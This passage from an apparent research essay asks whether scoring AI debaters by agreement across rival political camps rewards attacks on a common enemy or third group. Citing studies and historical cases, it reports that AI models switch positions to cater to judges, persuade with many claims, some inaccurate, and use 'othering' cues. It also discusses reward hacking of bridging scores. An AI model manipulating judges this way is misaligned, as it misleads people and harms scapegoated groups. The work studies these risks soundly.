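Li and colleagues also worry that the notes will all start to sound alike. A model trained to win approval from every kind of rater will avoid anything that might annoy one of them, and will settle into what the paper calls an "optimally inoffensive" style. Human writers with more distinctive styles might then stop writing notes.

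Their remedy for this uniformity is to also reward models for notes that are new in style or take a different angle, so that training doesn't stop at the first safe formula it finds. This could make helpfulness hacking worse. A model that explores more widely will try more kinds of appeal, including appeals to shared biases, and any that work will score higher. For example, it could learn that blaming a foreign company pleases both camps, which a model stuck in a bland style might never learn.

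One proposal for improving accuracy is to help human raters by having two AI systems argue over a note in front of them, one attacking its sources and logic and the other defending it. This uses debate to support bridging, the reverse of using rival camps to judge a debate. It might catch a false citation, but it would work less well against an accurate note that appeals to a prejudice the rater already holds.

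### Avoiding the subject

Selecting for approval across camps can favor bland political writing, and there is some evidence of this. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied bridging-based ranking to a dataset of 70 million web links shared on Facebook in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*. A simple version of the method raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics, even though nobody was trying to game the system. Few articles about abortion please both sides, so a ranking that rewards pleasing both sides will tend to show fewer of them.

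Milli and colleagues suggest that a platform could take account of topic when it ranks posts. A debate does this automatically, because every speech has to address the same question. Debater A can't switch from solar panels to kittens. But A can choose which parts of the question to discuss. In invented points for each sentence:

| Sentence in Debater A's speech | Left | Right | Lower of the two |
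|---|---|---|---|
| The tariff would strengthen the unions | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| The tariff is worth a slower switch to solar | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| Average of the two sentences above | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Every household deserves panels that last | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| An attack on the foreign manufacturer | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first two sentences address the question the judges have to decide, but A does better by leaving them out. The line about panels that last doesn't help a judge decide, but it beats a frank discussion because nobody objects to it. Tessler and colleagues raise a similar concern about the Habermas Machine, which wrote informative statements for groups of five. They warn that optimizing for the approval of much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

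Debate offers some protection against blandness. If Debater A says that every household deserves panels that last, Debater B can say it too, and then neither gains. B can't as easily borrow A's attack on the manufacturer, because it supports only A's side. A fact-checking note or group statement only has to be acceptable, but a debater's speech has to move judges towards one answer over another. Systems that select for approval may therefore produce bland text in cases where a debater would attack a common enemy. If so, the harmless tone of most AI-written notes is weak evidence about how debaters would behave.

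### Debaters who know their judge

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether models take account of who is judging them. The researchers asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. They kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently when the wording changed. Then they described to each model a judge whose character clashed with its view and let it choose which side to defend. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, might face a vindictive judge who believed in vigilante justice.

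The models often switched from their original position to one that would suit the judge. They switched much less often when they received no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

The judge described to the models was fictional, and the AI model that actually decided the debates had instructions to be objective and played no character. The models may have lost some debates by catering to the fictional judge, because they were more persuasive when they argued for what they had originally believed. An AI evaluator nonetheless rated their arguments against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

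Nobody had trained these models to win debates, so they seem to cater to judges by default. Training them to win would presumably strengthen the habit. But each model faced one judge with one set of views, and could please that judge by changing sides. If a left-wing and a right-wing judge disagree about a tariff, neither side of the debate will please both. A debater could then look for the best evidence, say as little as possible, or find something that both judges dislike. We can't tell from the experiment which of these a model would choose.

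### Many claims, true or false

Skill at persuasion matters as well as willingness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had spent eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

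Hackenburg and colleagues split the participants by 14 characteristics, some of them political, and found a significant AI advantage in 45 of the resulting 49 subgroups. Only two characteristics clearly affected its size: how much people already agreed with the policy, and how much they thought they knew about it. Among people who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up in favour, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Designers of cross-group scoring can conclude that AI persuasion is not limited to one camp.

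The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced the AI to write at human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the 13 groups in the comparison, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

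Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. They felt they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

This is probably the best-documented shared bias that an AI debater could exploit, and it doesn't involve an enemy. If the number of claims impresses judges in every camp, Debater A can raise its score on both the left and the right by listing three dozen figures about panel prices, some of them wrong. The evidence isn't conclusive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that more claims might also help by making each person more likely to hear an argument that matters to them, which would be a better reason to change one's mind. Their participants also heard from only one persuader at a time, whereas in a debate Debater B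 could point out as many of the errors as it had space for.

In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections but not about debate, because judges vote as soon as they have read the transcript and the debater's reward depends on that vote.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade by providing information, a strategy that had done well in earlier research. So the experiment can't show whether giving many facts persuades better than attacking a common enemy, or whether combining the two would work better than either alone.

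### What a direct test would look like

AI systems can win approval from rival camps, and they adjust their position to suit a judge. They might combine the two by attacking a common enemy, but this is still speculation. None of these studies reports counting how often AI output blames an outsider, so even a strong tendency to do so could have gone unnoticed.

X publishes the notes and their ratings, so an easy first check would be to compare notes that blame a foreign government or an unpopular company with notes that make the same correction without blaming anyone. If the blaming notes scored higher with both left-leaning and right-leaning raters, the bridging algorithm would already be rewarding common-enemy appeals. The system in *Supernotes* writes 100 drafts for each post, which would allow a more precise test. Researchers could switch off its filter for neutral language and see whether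 the drafts that the simulated jury picks contain more blame than the ones it rejects.

The decisive experiment would train one group of debaters on scores from left-wing judges alone, a second on a simple headcount of a mixed panel, and a third on the minimum of the two camps' scores. All three groups would argue for and against the solar tariff and other policies, and readers who did not know each debater's group would count the partisan cues and the attacks on outsiders. If cross-group scoring works as its supporters hope, the third group would use fewer partisan cues than the other two and attack outsiders no more often. If the ten-sentence model is right, the third group would drop the partisan cues and attack the foreign manufacturer instead.

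## Does agreement between rivals shift hostility to a third group?

In 1949, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a boys' summer camp in Connecticut as an experiment in creating and then reducing hostility between groups. They divided the boys, mostly aged 11 or 12, into the Red Devils and the Bulldogs and set them against each other in competitions. Then they had the two groups play together against a softball team from outside the camp. Bazar reports in *Journey to Robbers Cave* that this common enemy brought only temporary peace and created a new conflict with a third group.

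In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif called a common enemy effective at reducing conflict between groups, but warned that uniting some groups against others leads to bigger conflicts in the long run. An AI debater whose reward depends only on the verdict would have no incentive to avoid those later conflicts.

### Shared goals at Robbers Cave

Sherif held his best-known camp in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, this time without a common enemy. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) explains that using one "necessarily implies widening the area of conflict".

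The groups were the Rattlers, with eleven boys, and the Eagles, who ended up with nine. A tournament turned them against each other, and they soon raided each other's cabins. The researchers first tried bringing the groups together for meals and films, which led to insults and food fights. On the Fourth of July both groups set off firecrackers in the same place without mixing, and a Rattler accused an Eagle of shooting a rock into the air and hitting him on the head.

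The researchers then introduced superordinate goals, meaning goals that both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. They secretly shut off the camp's water and stuffed sacking into the tap on the storage tank. The boys searched the pipeline in separate parties, met at the tank and took turns trying to clear the tap. By supper they were throwing food at each other again, but more shared problems followed over the next few days. The groups pooled their money to hire a film, and they worked together to start a stalled truck that was needed to fetch their lunch. The hostility gradually faded:

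| | After the conflict | After the shared goals |
|---|---|---|
| Rattlers' choices of friends that went to Eagles | 6.4% | 36.4% |
| Eagles' choices of friends that went to Rattlers | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Rattlers' ratings of Eagles that were unfavourable | 53% | 4.5% |
| Eagles' ratings of Rattlers that were unfavourable | 76.9% | 22.6% |

The boys managed this without a new enemy. The staff had given them a possible one by saying that vandals sometimes tampered with the water system, so that the boys wouldn't blame the staff. But the boys spent the afternoon working on the tap, not looking for vandals, and nobody was to blame for the price of the film or the stalled truck.

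Critics have questioned how much the camps proved. Bazar explains that Sherif ended a 1953 camp early because the boys discovered the experiment, and that he later blamed "unfavorable conditions". Sherif's summaries merged the three camps, although only the last one ended in reconciliation. The researchers never told the boys what they had taken part in, and some found out half a century later, when the writer Gina Perry interviewed them.

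The camps are also weak evidence that shared goals are better for third groups than common enemies are. Nobody tried both methods under the same conditions, and the softball team faced boys from a different camp. The Robbers Cave boys had few outsiders to turn against, whereas judges in a debate about imported solar panels will have many in mind. The researchers chose an isolated site, and they took the boys to Cedar Lake for an overnight trip partly because hardly anyone went there.

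### East Germans, West Germans and foreigners

German unification in 1990 offered a test on a much larger scale. Two populations became one nation, but many West Germans resented the cost and many East Germans felt the West looked down on them. In *Is there any scapegoat around?*, Kessler and Mummendey (2001) studied what happens to conflict when people start to think of themselves as members of a wider group. They followed East Germans through three rounds of surveys and used West Germans as a comparison group.

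Conflict between East and West Germans was higher when people thought in terms of East and West, and conflict between Germans and foreigners was higher when people thought of themselves as German. The conditions that fed the first conflict also influenced the second, so a wider identity could redirect a grievance without removing its cause. Kessler and Mummendey called this recategorization a "2-edged instrument" because it can reduce conflict within the wider group while starting conflict with outsiders.

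*Race for Second Place?*, a later study of anti-Muslim feeling in eastern Germany, suggests how this might happen. Many East Germans have said they feel like second-class citizens, or even like immigrants in their own country. They also increasingly see immigrant groups overcoming similar obstacles and getting ahead. An East German who resents West Germans for their higher status may therefore come to see immigrants as competitors.

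Following the same people over time is better than surveying them once, but it can't establish cause and effect. Losing a job, for example, might make someone both identify more strongly as German and resent foreigners. To rule this out, researchers have to randomly assign some people to think about the nation and others not to.

Wojcieszak and Garrett (2018), in *Social Identity, Selective Exposure, and Affective Polarization*, primed national identity in three online experiments on feelings about undocumented immigrants. In two of them, participants could choose which articles about immigration to read. The priming made the feelings of people who opposed immigration more polarized and led them to read more anti-immigration articles, which polarized them further. In one of these two experiments, reading more pro-immigration articles weakened the effect. People who supported immigration did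 not become more polarized in either.

The experiments suggest that even a line that blames nobody, such as "we have always been a nation of builders", could harden some judges against outsiders if they were already inclined that way. The judges couldn't pick their own articles, so only the direct effect would remain. But if most opponents of immigration were in the right-wing camp, the change would occur mostly in that camp, and it might not affect anyone's verdict on the tariff. The extra hostility would then neither raise nor lower the debater's cross-group score.

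### When a wider "us" does not need a "them"

Among some Germans, national identity goes with less hostility to outsiders. Hamidou-Schmidt and Mayer (2021), in *The Relation Between Social Identities and Outgroup Hostility Among German Immigrant-Origin Citizens*, analysed interviews with 480 Germans of Turkish descent and 471 Russian Germans, most of whom are ethnic Germans whose ancestors had moved to Russia. Interviewers asked how people would feel if a relative married someone from various groups, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 (totally approve) to 4 (totally oppose). The table compares people with the strongest German identity to otherwise similar people with the weakest:

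| Group that the relative marries into | Difference among Germans of Turkish descent | Difference among Russian Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Germans with no migration background | −0.93 | −0.16 |
| The other immigrant group | −0.97 | −0.14 |
| Syrians | −0.61 | −0.22 |

Among Germans of Turkish descent, a stronger German identity went with less opposition to all three groups. The result for Syrians is the most surprising, because most Syrians in Germany were recent refugees and not part of the wider "us". None of the differences among Russian Germans was statistically significant. These are correlations from a single survey, so tolerance may lead people to feel German rather than the reverse.

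Hamidou-Schmidt and Mayer suggest that national identity works differently for people who share the majority's ethnic background. For them, "German" can mean the group they were born into, and a stronger German identity makes them distinguish more sharply between that group and everyone else. A German of Turkish descent who feels German must have a broader idea of what a German is. An appeal to the nation could therefore have opposite effects on two judges from the same camp.

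How people define the wider group may matter too. *When does activating diversity alleviate, when does it increase intergroup bias?* describes a proposal by the psychologists Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel. If people value Europe because it contains Britons, Germans and Italians, none of these nations can claim to be the standard for the rest, and each has less reason to look down on the others. That should help groups inside Europe, but it is less clear that it would help people from outside, since even a very diverse group could still treat them as outsiders.

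A group that combines former rivals seems most likely to turn hostile to a third group when a contest with outsiders unites its members, as in the softball match, or when they already resent someone outside it. The risk is lower when the group has a practical problem to solve that needs everyone's help, or when its members see it as open to people unlike themselves. A debate about a tariff on foreign panels carries the risk of a contest with outsiders from the start, because the question itself sets the nation against them. Debater A could present the tariff as a shared project to keep the lights on, but in the ten-sentence speech that would replace attacks worth 3 points each, so training would favour the project only if it scored as many points as those attacks.

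### The agreement of 1942

A serious American example of rivals agreeing at a third group's expense comes from the Second World War. In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, signed an order that let the army exclude anyone it chose from designated military areas. Earl Warren, the Republican attorney general of California, had pressed for the removal of Japanese Americans. The army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, about two-thirds of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast and held them in camps.

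Congress supported the policy with Public Law 503, which made it a crime to disobey the army's exclusion orders. According to the Congressional Record, both chambers passed the bill by voice vote on 19 March 1942, with no recorded votes against it. Robert Taft, a leading Republican senator, complained that it was the sloppiest criminal law he had ever seen, but let it pass.

Congress later set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians to investigate. In its report, *Personal Justice Denied* (1982), the commission concluded that military necessity had not justified the policy and attributed the decisions to "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". It found no documented case of espionage or sabotage by a Japanese American or Japanese resident on the West Coast.

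The victims had little say in this. Federal law barred Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens, so they couldn't vote, and many of their American-born children were too young. The United States was also at war with Germany and Italy, but it did not remove American citizens of German or Italian descent en masse. Those citizens were far more numerous and had much more political influence.

Hawaii is a useful comparison with the West Coast because it was closer to Japan and had already been attacked. People of Japanese ancestry made up more than a third of its population, but the authorities detained only about 1% of them. The commission thought their numbers were one reason, since detaining a third of the population would have wrecked the local economy. It also pointed out that Hawaii had better race relations than the West Coast, so numbers can't explain the whole difference.

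The case shows why agreement between rivals is poor evidence that a policy is fair to people outside both camps. If someone had asked a panel of Democrats and Republicans to score the removal of Japanese Americans in March 1942, both groups would probably have scored it well. But the case doesn't show that a common enemy made them agree. Hostility to Japanese immigrants was decades older than the war, and politicians of both parties had long exploited it. Some West Coast farmers also stood to gain from the removal of their Japanese American competitors.

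### The cost to people without judges

A third group is made up of people who are affected by the question or blamed in the debate but have no judges on the panel. In the tariff debate, the foreign manufacturer's workers are a third group. They can affect Debater A's score only if some judges care about them.

Suppose that an attack on a third group would earn *a* points in each camp if nobody cared about its targets. Suppose also that the judges think it does those targets *h* points of harm, and that camp *g* gives this harm a weight of *w_g*, where 0 means that the camp doesn't care at all. Then

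points earned in camp *g* = *a* − *w_g* × *h*.

The reward under the minimum depends on the camp that cares more about the manufacturer's workers. Let *a* be 3, as in the ten-sentence speech, and let *h* be 10. If neither camp cares about the workers, the attack earns 3 points and beats a sentence of evidence, which earns 2. If the left gives the workers a weight of 0.15 and the right gives them none, the attack earns 1.5 points on the left and 3 on the right. The minimum is 1.5, so A does better with evidence. Under a simple average, the attack would earn 2.25, and A would keep it.

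An advantage of cross-group scoring is that attacking a third group doesn't help a debater if judges in even one camp sympathize with that group. In many countries, for example, a debater who blamed immigrants for a shortage of factory jobs would lose the support of left-wing judges. Even without rival camps on a panel, blaming immigrants can backfire, as it did in the 15-country experiment.

The protection doesn't extend to groups that neither camp cares about, which may include the foreign workers. The rule can therefore reduce hostility between the camps, and towards groups that one of them defends, by redirecting it at people neither camp defends. If debaters trained on hundreds of questions, they might repeatedly blame the same few undefended groups.

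A debater can also make its targets easier to ignore. In the formula, *h* is the harm that the judges notice, which may be much less than the harm done. Blaming "the manufacturer" brings to mind a company, although its workers may lose their jobs if the tariff succeeds. Judges who would feel uneasy about an attack on those workers might not think of them.

Some third groups deserve more concern than others. Executives and billionaires may have no judges on the panel, but they have lawyers, money and easy access to the press. An attack on them may still spread to weaker groups. Bonikowski and Zhang note in *Populism as Dog Whistle Politics* that radical-right candidates have often combined anti-elite rhetoric with hostility to immigrants and minorities. Cross-group scoring would discourage this combination if the left-wing judges objected to it, but not if both camps disliked the same minority.

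Hostility to foreigners can also fall on fellow citizens, as it did in 1942. Suppose that the manufacturer is Chinese and that Americans of Chinese descent make up 2% of the judges in each camp. If the attack turned all of them against the tariff, A would lose at most 2 percentage points in each camp. A would still gain overall if the attack won 3 points from everyone else. A small minority can therefore have judges in both camps but almost no influence on the score. One possible remedy is to add judges specifically for third groups, though someone has to decide which groups get them.

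A debater can also shift costs to a third group without provoking hostility. Suppose Debater A proposes a tariff to please the economic nationalists and a large subsidy to keep solar panels cheap for the climate campaigners. A suggests that the government borrow to pay for the subsidy. Both camps get what they want, and A has attacked nobody. Much of the bill would go to future taxpayers, including some who are too young to judge the debate and others not yet born.

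## When is an appeal against a common enemy a fair argument?

So far, Debater A's attack on the foreign manufacturer has appealed only to bias. It earns 3 points in each camp and gives the judges no information about the tariff. Real attacks are often more informative. Suppose the manufacturer's government held up panel shipments to a neighbouring country during a border dispute two years ago. Judges deciding whether to rely on these panels ought to know that, and they may reasonably trust the supplier less because of it. Some elites are at fault too. If factory owners took public money to stay open and then closed anyway, that belongs in a debate about protecting factories.

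A rule that penalized every attack on an outsider would give A an incentive to leave such facts out. In the earlier formula, a line like this earns some of its points through merit, m, and some through shared bias, b. In a fair appeal, b would be zero. The verdicts show only the total, so separating m from b requires looking at the argument itself.

### Three conditions

Philosophers who study argument face a similar problem with the ad hominem, an attack on the person making a claim instead of on the claim. Textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. Douglas Walton, whose book *Media Argumentation* was discussed in Scientific American, sees such fallacies as corruptions of good arguments. He considers a personal attack usually fallacious, but legitimate when the criticism relates to the point at issue. For example, a witness's perjury conviction, unlike their divorce, is relevant to whether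 to believe them.

Accusations of bias work in much the same way. Suppose Debater B cites a study predicting that the tariff would raise panel prices by 20%, and A points out that the manufacturer paid for it. The funding is a reason to check the study's methods and perhaps to give it less weight, but it is no reason to think prices would stay the same. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) discusses a more drastic move, in which a speaker claims that the opponent's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain view at all. A would make this move by telling the judges to ignore anyone who profits from imports, even though importers may know better than anyone what panels cost.

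The manufacturer isn't a speaker in the debate, so the judges mostly need to know how it behaves, not whether to believe it. The same reasoning still suggests three conditions for a fair appeal against a common enemy:

1. The charge is true.
2. It bears on the question.
3. It moves the judge no further than the facts warrant.

"We depend on a hostile supplier" can be a fair argument. It is true if most of the country's panels come from one place and the government there has used exports as a threat. It is relevant because a tariff might reduce that dependence by encouraging production at home. The third condition needs more care. If shipments stopped, the country would lose new installations, but the panels already on roofs would keep working. A's earlier line about a foreign rival, "Let's not hand them the switch", suggests that the rival could turn off the existing solar power too.

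"They are laughing at us" fails on relevance. The manufacturer's executives may really be laughing, but that doesn't change how many jobs the tariff would save or how much it would add to prices.

Other charges are only partly relevant. Suppose the manufacturer mistreats its workers. This matters to the debate if a tariff would move business to better employers, but a tariff on all imported panels affects good and bad employers alike. The charge is a better argument for refusing to buy from that company.

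A judge can sometimes check the third condition with arithmetic. If there is a 10% chance of a cut-off in the next decade and it would cost the country $5 billion, the expected loss is $500 million. If the tariff would remove the risk but cost households $1 billion, the risk justifies only half the cost, and A needs other reasons for the rest. A judge who votes for the tariff on this ground alone has gone too far, unless they are willing to pay extra for safety, as people do when they insure a house. So even here, what the facts justify depends partly on the judge's values.

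### What counts as manipulation

Researchers have tried to make a similar distinction for AI systems. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find four ideas behind definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if it seems to reason or plan about how its behaviour serves an objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them.

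Debater A clearly has the incentive, because attacking the manufacturer raises its score. Intent is harder to establish, and researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Harm is no easier to establish, because deciding which changes of mind are harmful is a political question, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

If manipulation has to be covert, AI debaters seem largely innocent of it. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence counts as persuasion when people are aware of it and meaningfully assent to it. Judges know that both debaters are trying to win. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) both define manipulation in terms of a hidden objective, and A's objective is not hidden. But the judges don't know that A chose this argument because people like them had responded to it in training.

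But being open about an appeal doesn't make it fair. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, points out that people can openly manipulate others' emotions, sometimes with the victim's active cooperation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of a guilt trip, which can work on someone who knows exactly what is happening. A true appeal can also be unfair. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who tells you about recent plane crashes to keep you from boarding a plane. The crashes happened and have some bearing on whether to fly, so the story meets the first two conditions, but it fails the third.

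A definition from Google DeepMind comes closer to the three conditions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts and sound reasons that survive their scrutiny. Manipulation gets around people's ability to reason or weakens it, for instance by exploiting their biases. On this definition, using the judges' dislike of foreigners to win a vote is manipulation even if everyone can see it.

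The same researchers measured how often an AI model used manipulative cues, including "othering and maligning". In one part of a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Gemini 3 Pro tried to change participants' minds about a public policy, and another AI model searched its replies for eight such cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal and told not to deceive. Othering and maligning was among the three most common cues. People were more likely to change their minds in conversations that contained it, and less likely to in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. These correlations are exploratory, though, and telling the model to manipulate people did not make it more persuasive on public policy.

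### Why people would apply the conditions differently

Akbulut and colleagues compared the AI judge that looked for these cues with people. It agreed with experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but matched human raters only 57.3% of the time on difficult ones. The experts and laypeople didn't agree with each other either. They scored −0.046 on a small sample of difficult cases, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An earlier version of the AI judge had flagged all of these cases as manipulative, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be better. But we should expect difficult cases from a debater in training, because if it loses points for obvious smears, it has reason to write borderline ones.

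People seem to be good at recognizing obviously unfair arguments. Garssen's *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks* describes a large project in which people consistently judged clear violations of the rules of discussion to be unreasonable.

Part of the difficulty is that people understand the words in the conditions differently. One judge calls a supplier hostile because it has threatened an embargo, another because it sells panels for less than local factories can. Relevance depends on what someone thinks the debate is about, and a judge who thinks trade involves national dignity will say that "they are laughing at us" is relevant. A more detailed checklist would not necessarily help. Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, complains that Walton's approach hasn't been developed systematically enough to lead to true beliefs, and that many of the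 argument patterns it accepts are fallacious by that standard.

A more basic problem is that the people who apply the conditions may share the bias. If left and right both dislike the manufacturer, both will tend to find the charges against it believable, relevant and proportionate. Asking the two camps to judge whether an appeal is fair would then have the same flaw as cross-group scoring.

### Can agreement make an answer right?

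The third condition assumes that the facts support one conclusion more than another. But how many factory jobs would justify a slower switch to solar power may depend only on what people value. If so, a defender of cross-group scoring can make the stronger claim that agreement between rivals makes an answer right, rather than being evidence that it is right. When left and right have both freely accepted the tariff, it is hard to say what mistake they could have made.

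The philosopher John Rawls developed the best-known theory of this kind of agreement. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asks how a democracy can be stable when its citizens have incompatible religions and philosophies. He answers that they can support the same principles of justice for different moral reasons. In his main example, some citizens accept basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration, others because they follow the liberal philosophy of Kant or Mill, and others because they think the political values involved are important enough by themselves.

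Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as it suits both sides. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough. Rawls tells the two apart by asking whether each side would keep to the agreement if it became dominant.

The theory doesn't apply directly to a solar tariff. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and he wanted agreement that people would endorse "on due reflection", whereas most judges give a transcript less thought than that. In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1989) also denied that such a consensus was a way for the dominant group to justify the results it favoured. The distinction is still useful, especially if we add a second test of whether the judges would still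 agree once they learned what produced their agreement.

| Why both camps support the tariff | If one camp became dominant | Once the judges learned the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The left wants secure jobs, and the right wants a self-reliant country | Survives | Probably survives |
| The right accepts a subsidy it dislikes in return for the tariff | Collapses | Survives, since both knew it was a bargain |
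| Both dislike the manufacturer | Survives | May collapse |

Rawls's test detects bargains but not shared prejudices. Even if the right governed alone, it would dislike the manufacturer just as much. Dislike isn't a moral reason, as Rawls would reply, but people who share a prejudice usually think they have moral reasons for it.

The second test has a better chance of catching them. Organisers could tell the judges that support for the tariff was 50% among people who read only the facts and 60% among people who also read the attack, and then ask them to vote again. Some might realise they had been voting against a company rather than for a policy. The test fits Rawls's requirement that the justification for political principles be available to every citizen. It also fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which rational persuasion means using honest arguments so that people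 "authentically endorse" their new beliefs.

The test can pass unfair appeals and reject fair ones. The philosopher Audrey Yap argues that a bias can keep making bad personal attacks persuasive even after people recognize that the bias is unjustified. Judges who are told that a line exploited their dislike of the manufacturer may reject a charge that was true and relevant.

Some prejudices persist however much people reflect on them. In a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) raises the case of Stephen Douglas, who argued against Abraham Lincoln in 1858 that the country should set aside the morality of slavery and let each territory decide for itself. Sandel asks how Rawls can oppose slavery without relying on the kind of wider moral view his theory tries to avoid. One answer is that Rawls's theory starts from the premise that people are free and equal, which slavery denies.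 But Americans disagreed about that premise in 1858, and enslaved people, who had the most at stake, could not vote.

### Every "we" has a "they"

In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000) argues that politics always creates an "us" by determining a "them", and that any consensus involves some form of exclusion. If so, a speech that unites left and right without naming an enemy still excludes people without mentioning them. For example, the two sides would leave out factory workers at home if they agreed to import cheap panels, or those abroad if they agreed on the tariff.

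Mouffe's view does not excuse common-enemy appeals, because it distinguishes an enemy, whom we want to destroy, from an adversary, whose ideas we fight while accepting their right to defend them. Democratic politics, in this view, should turn enemies into adversaries. Debater A could treat the manufacturer more like an adversary by saying that it makes good panels and that the country wants some of that business. The comparison is loose, because Mouffe's adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality within a democracy, and a foreign company is outside that democracy. By Mouffe's standards, cross-group scoring may even reward the opposite of what it should, because left and right are adversaries who ought to keep arguing, and the rule rewards a debater for ending their argument by turning both sides against a foreign company.

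Mouffe's claim is hard to test, since any decision leaves somebody out in some sense. There is evidence against a strong version of it, that every "we" needs a "they" to hate. The boys at Robbers Cave worked together to start a stalled truck, with nobody to blame for the breakdown, and Germans of Turkish descent with a stronger German identity were less opposed to Syrians. The weaker version, that agreement leaves someone outside it worse off, is more plausible. To account for it, organisers running the second test could tell the judges who would lose out from the policy they had agreed on, as well as which line had moved them. If support for the tariff fell once the judges thought about the manufacturer's workers, that support had depended on overlooking them.

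### Is patriotism a reason or a bias?

Debater A's line about "a nation of builders" attacks nobody, and many people would say that love of country is a good reason to support a tariff. Judges can't weigh 4,000 jobs against a 6% rise in prices without caring about something. Concern for the climate is a sentiment too, and it would be odd to call it merit but call loyalty to fellow citizens bias. *Democratic Politics and Conflict*, which sets out Mouffe's approach, describes emotions as the moving force of politics. Carroll and colleagues point out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking don't seem clearly manipulative, even if they tell people nothing new.

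Arguing from what people already believe is also a respectable method. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* defends it as a legitimate way to make opponents accept the consequences of their own commitments, though it has limited value as proof. If both camps care about the country's independence, A may show them what follows from that.

The case against using patriotism as a premise is that it usually affects judges' factual beliefs as well as their values. A patriotic judge may believe accusations against foreigners on thin evidence, or overrate domestic factories. Patriotism can also easily support either answer. Debater A can say that a proud country makes its own panels, and Debater B that a free country lets people buy the panels they like. If patriotism supports both sides equally, it gives no reason to choose either, and the vote will go to whoever invoked it more skilfully.

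Both arguments are right about different parts of the judge's decision. Patriotism may help the judge decide how much the 4,000 jobs matter, but it can't show whether the tariff would save 4,000 jobs or 400. A judge who believes the higher number because it makes the country look good has made an ordinary factual error, which we can recognize without a theory of value.

Judges can also be wrong about their own values. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. If we take those conditions to include good information and time to think, a judge has made an error when they would take back their vote after calmly reviewing what persuaded them. They might notice that they would have forgiven a company from their own country for the same behaviour.

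The remaining case is a judge who has thought it all through and still gives the manufacturer's workers no weight. This judge believes nothing false about the tariff and would vote the same way under semi-ideal conditions, so by Tarsney's standard nobody has manipulated them. Anyone can object to the vote, but people can call it an error only if they think moral questions have answers regardless of what anyone endorses, as many opponents of slavery did.

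## Could the opposing debater or a changed scoring rule stop these appeals?

Debate already relies on the opponent to expose bad arguments. When Debater A attacks the foreign manufacturer, Debater B can point out that the attack has no bearing on prices or jobs. Whether that is enough depends on how much the reply weakens the attack and whether B has a better use for its sentences.

### How strong a rebuttal has to be

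A speech of ten attacks earns Debater A 30 points in each camp. Suppose B replies with ten sentences of evidence against the tariff, worth 20 points, and also gets a free closing turn in which to rebut the attacks. If the rebuttal removes a share r of their force, B wins when

30 × (1 − r) < 20,

which means that r must be more than a third.

Rebuttal usually costs space, though. If B has to fit k sentences of rebuttal into its ten, it has room for only 10 − k sentences of evidence, and it wins when

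30 × (1 − r) < 2 × (10 − k), or r > (10 + 2k) / 30.

If B spends three sentences on rebuttal, it keeps 14 points of evidence and must remove over 53% of the attack's force, or 16 points. Each sentence of rebuttal must then remove more than 5 points, while a sentence of evidence earns only 2. If B spent only one sentence on rebuttal, that sentence would have to remove over 12 points.

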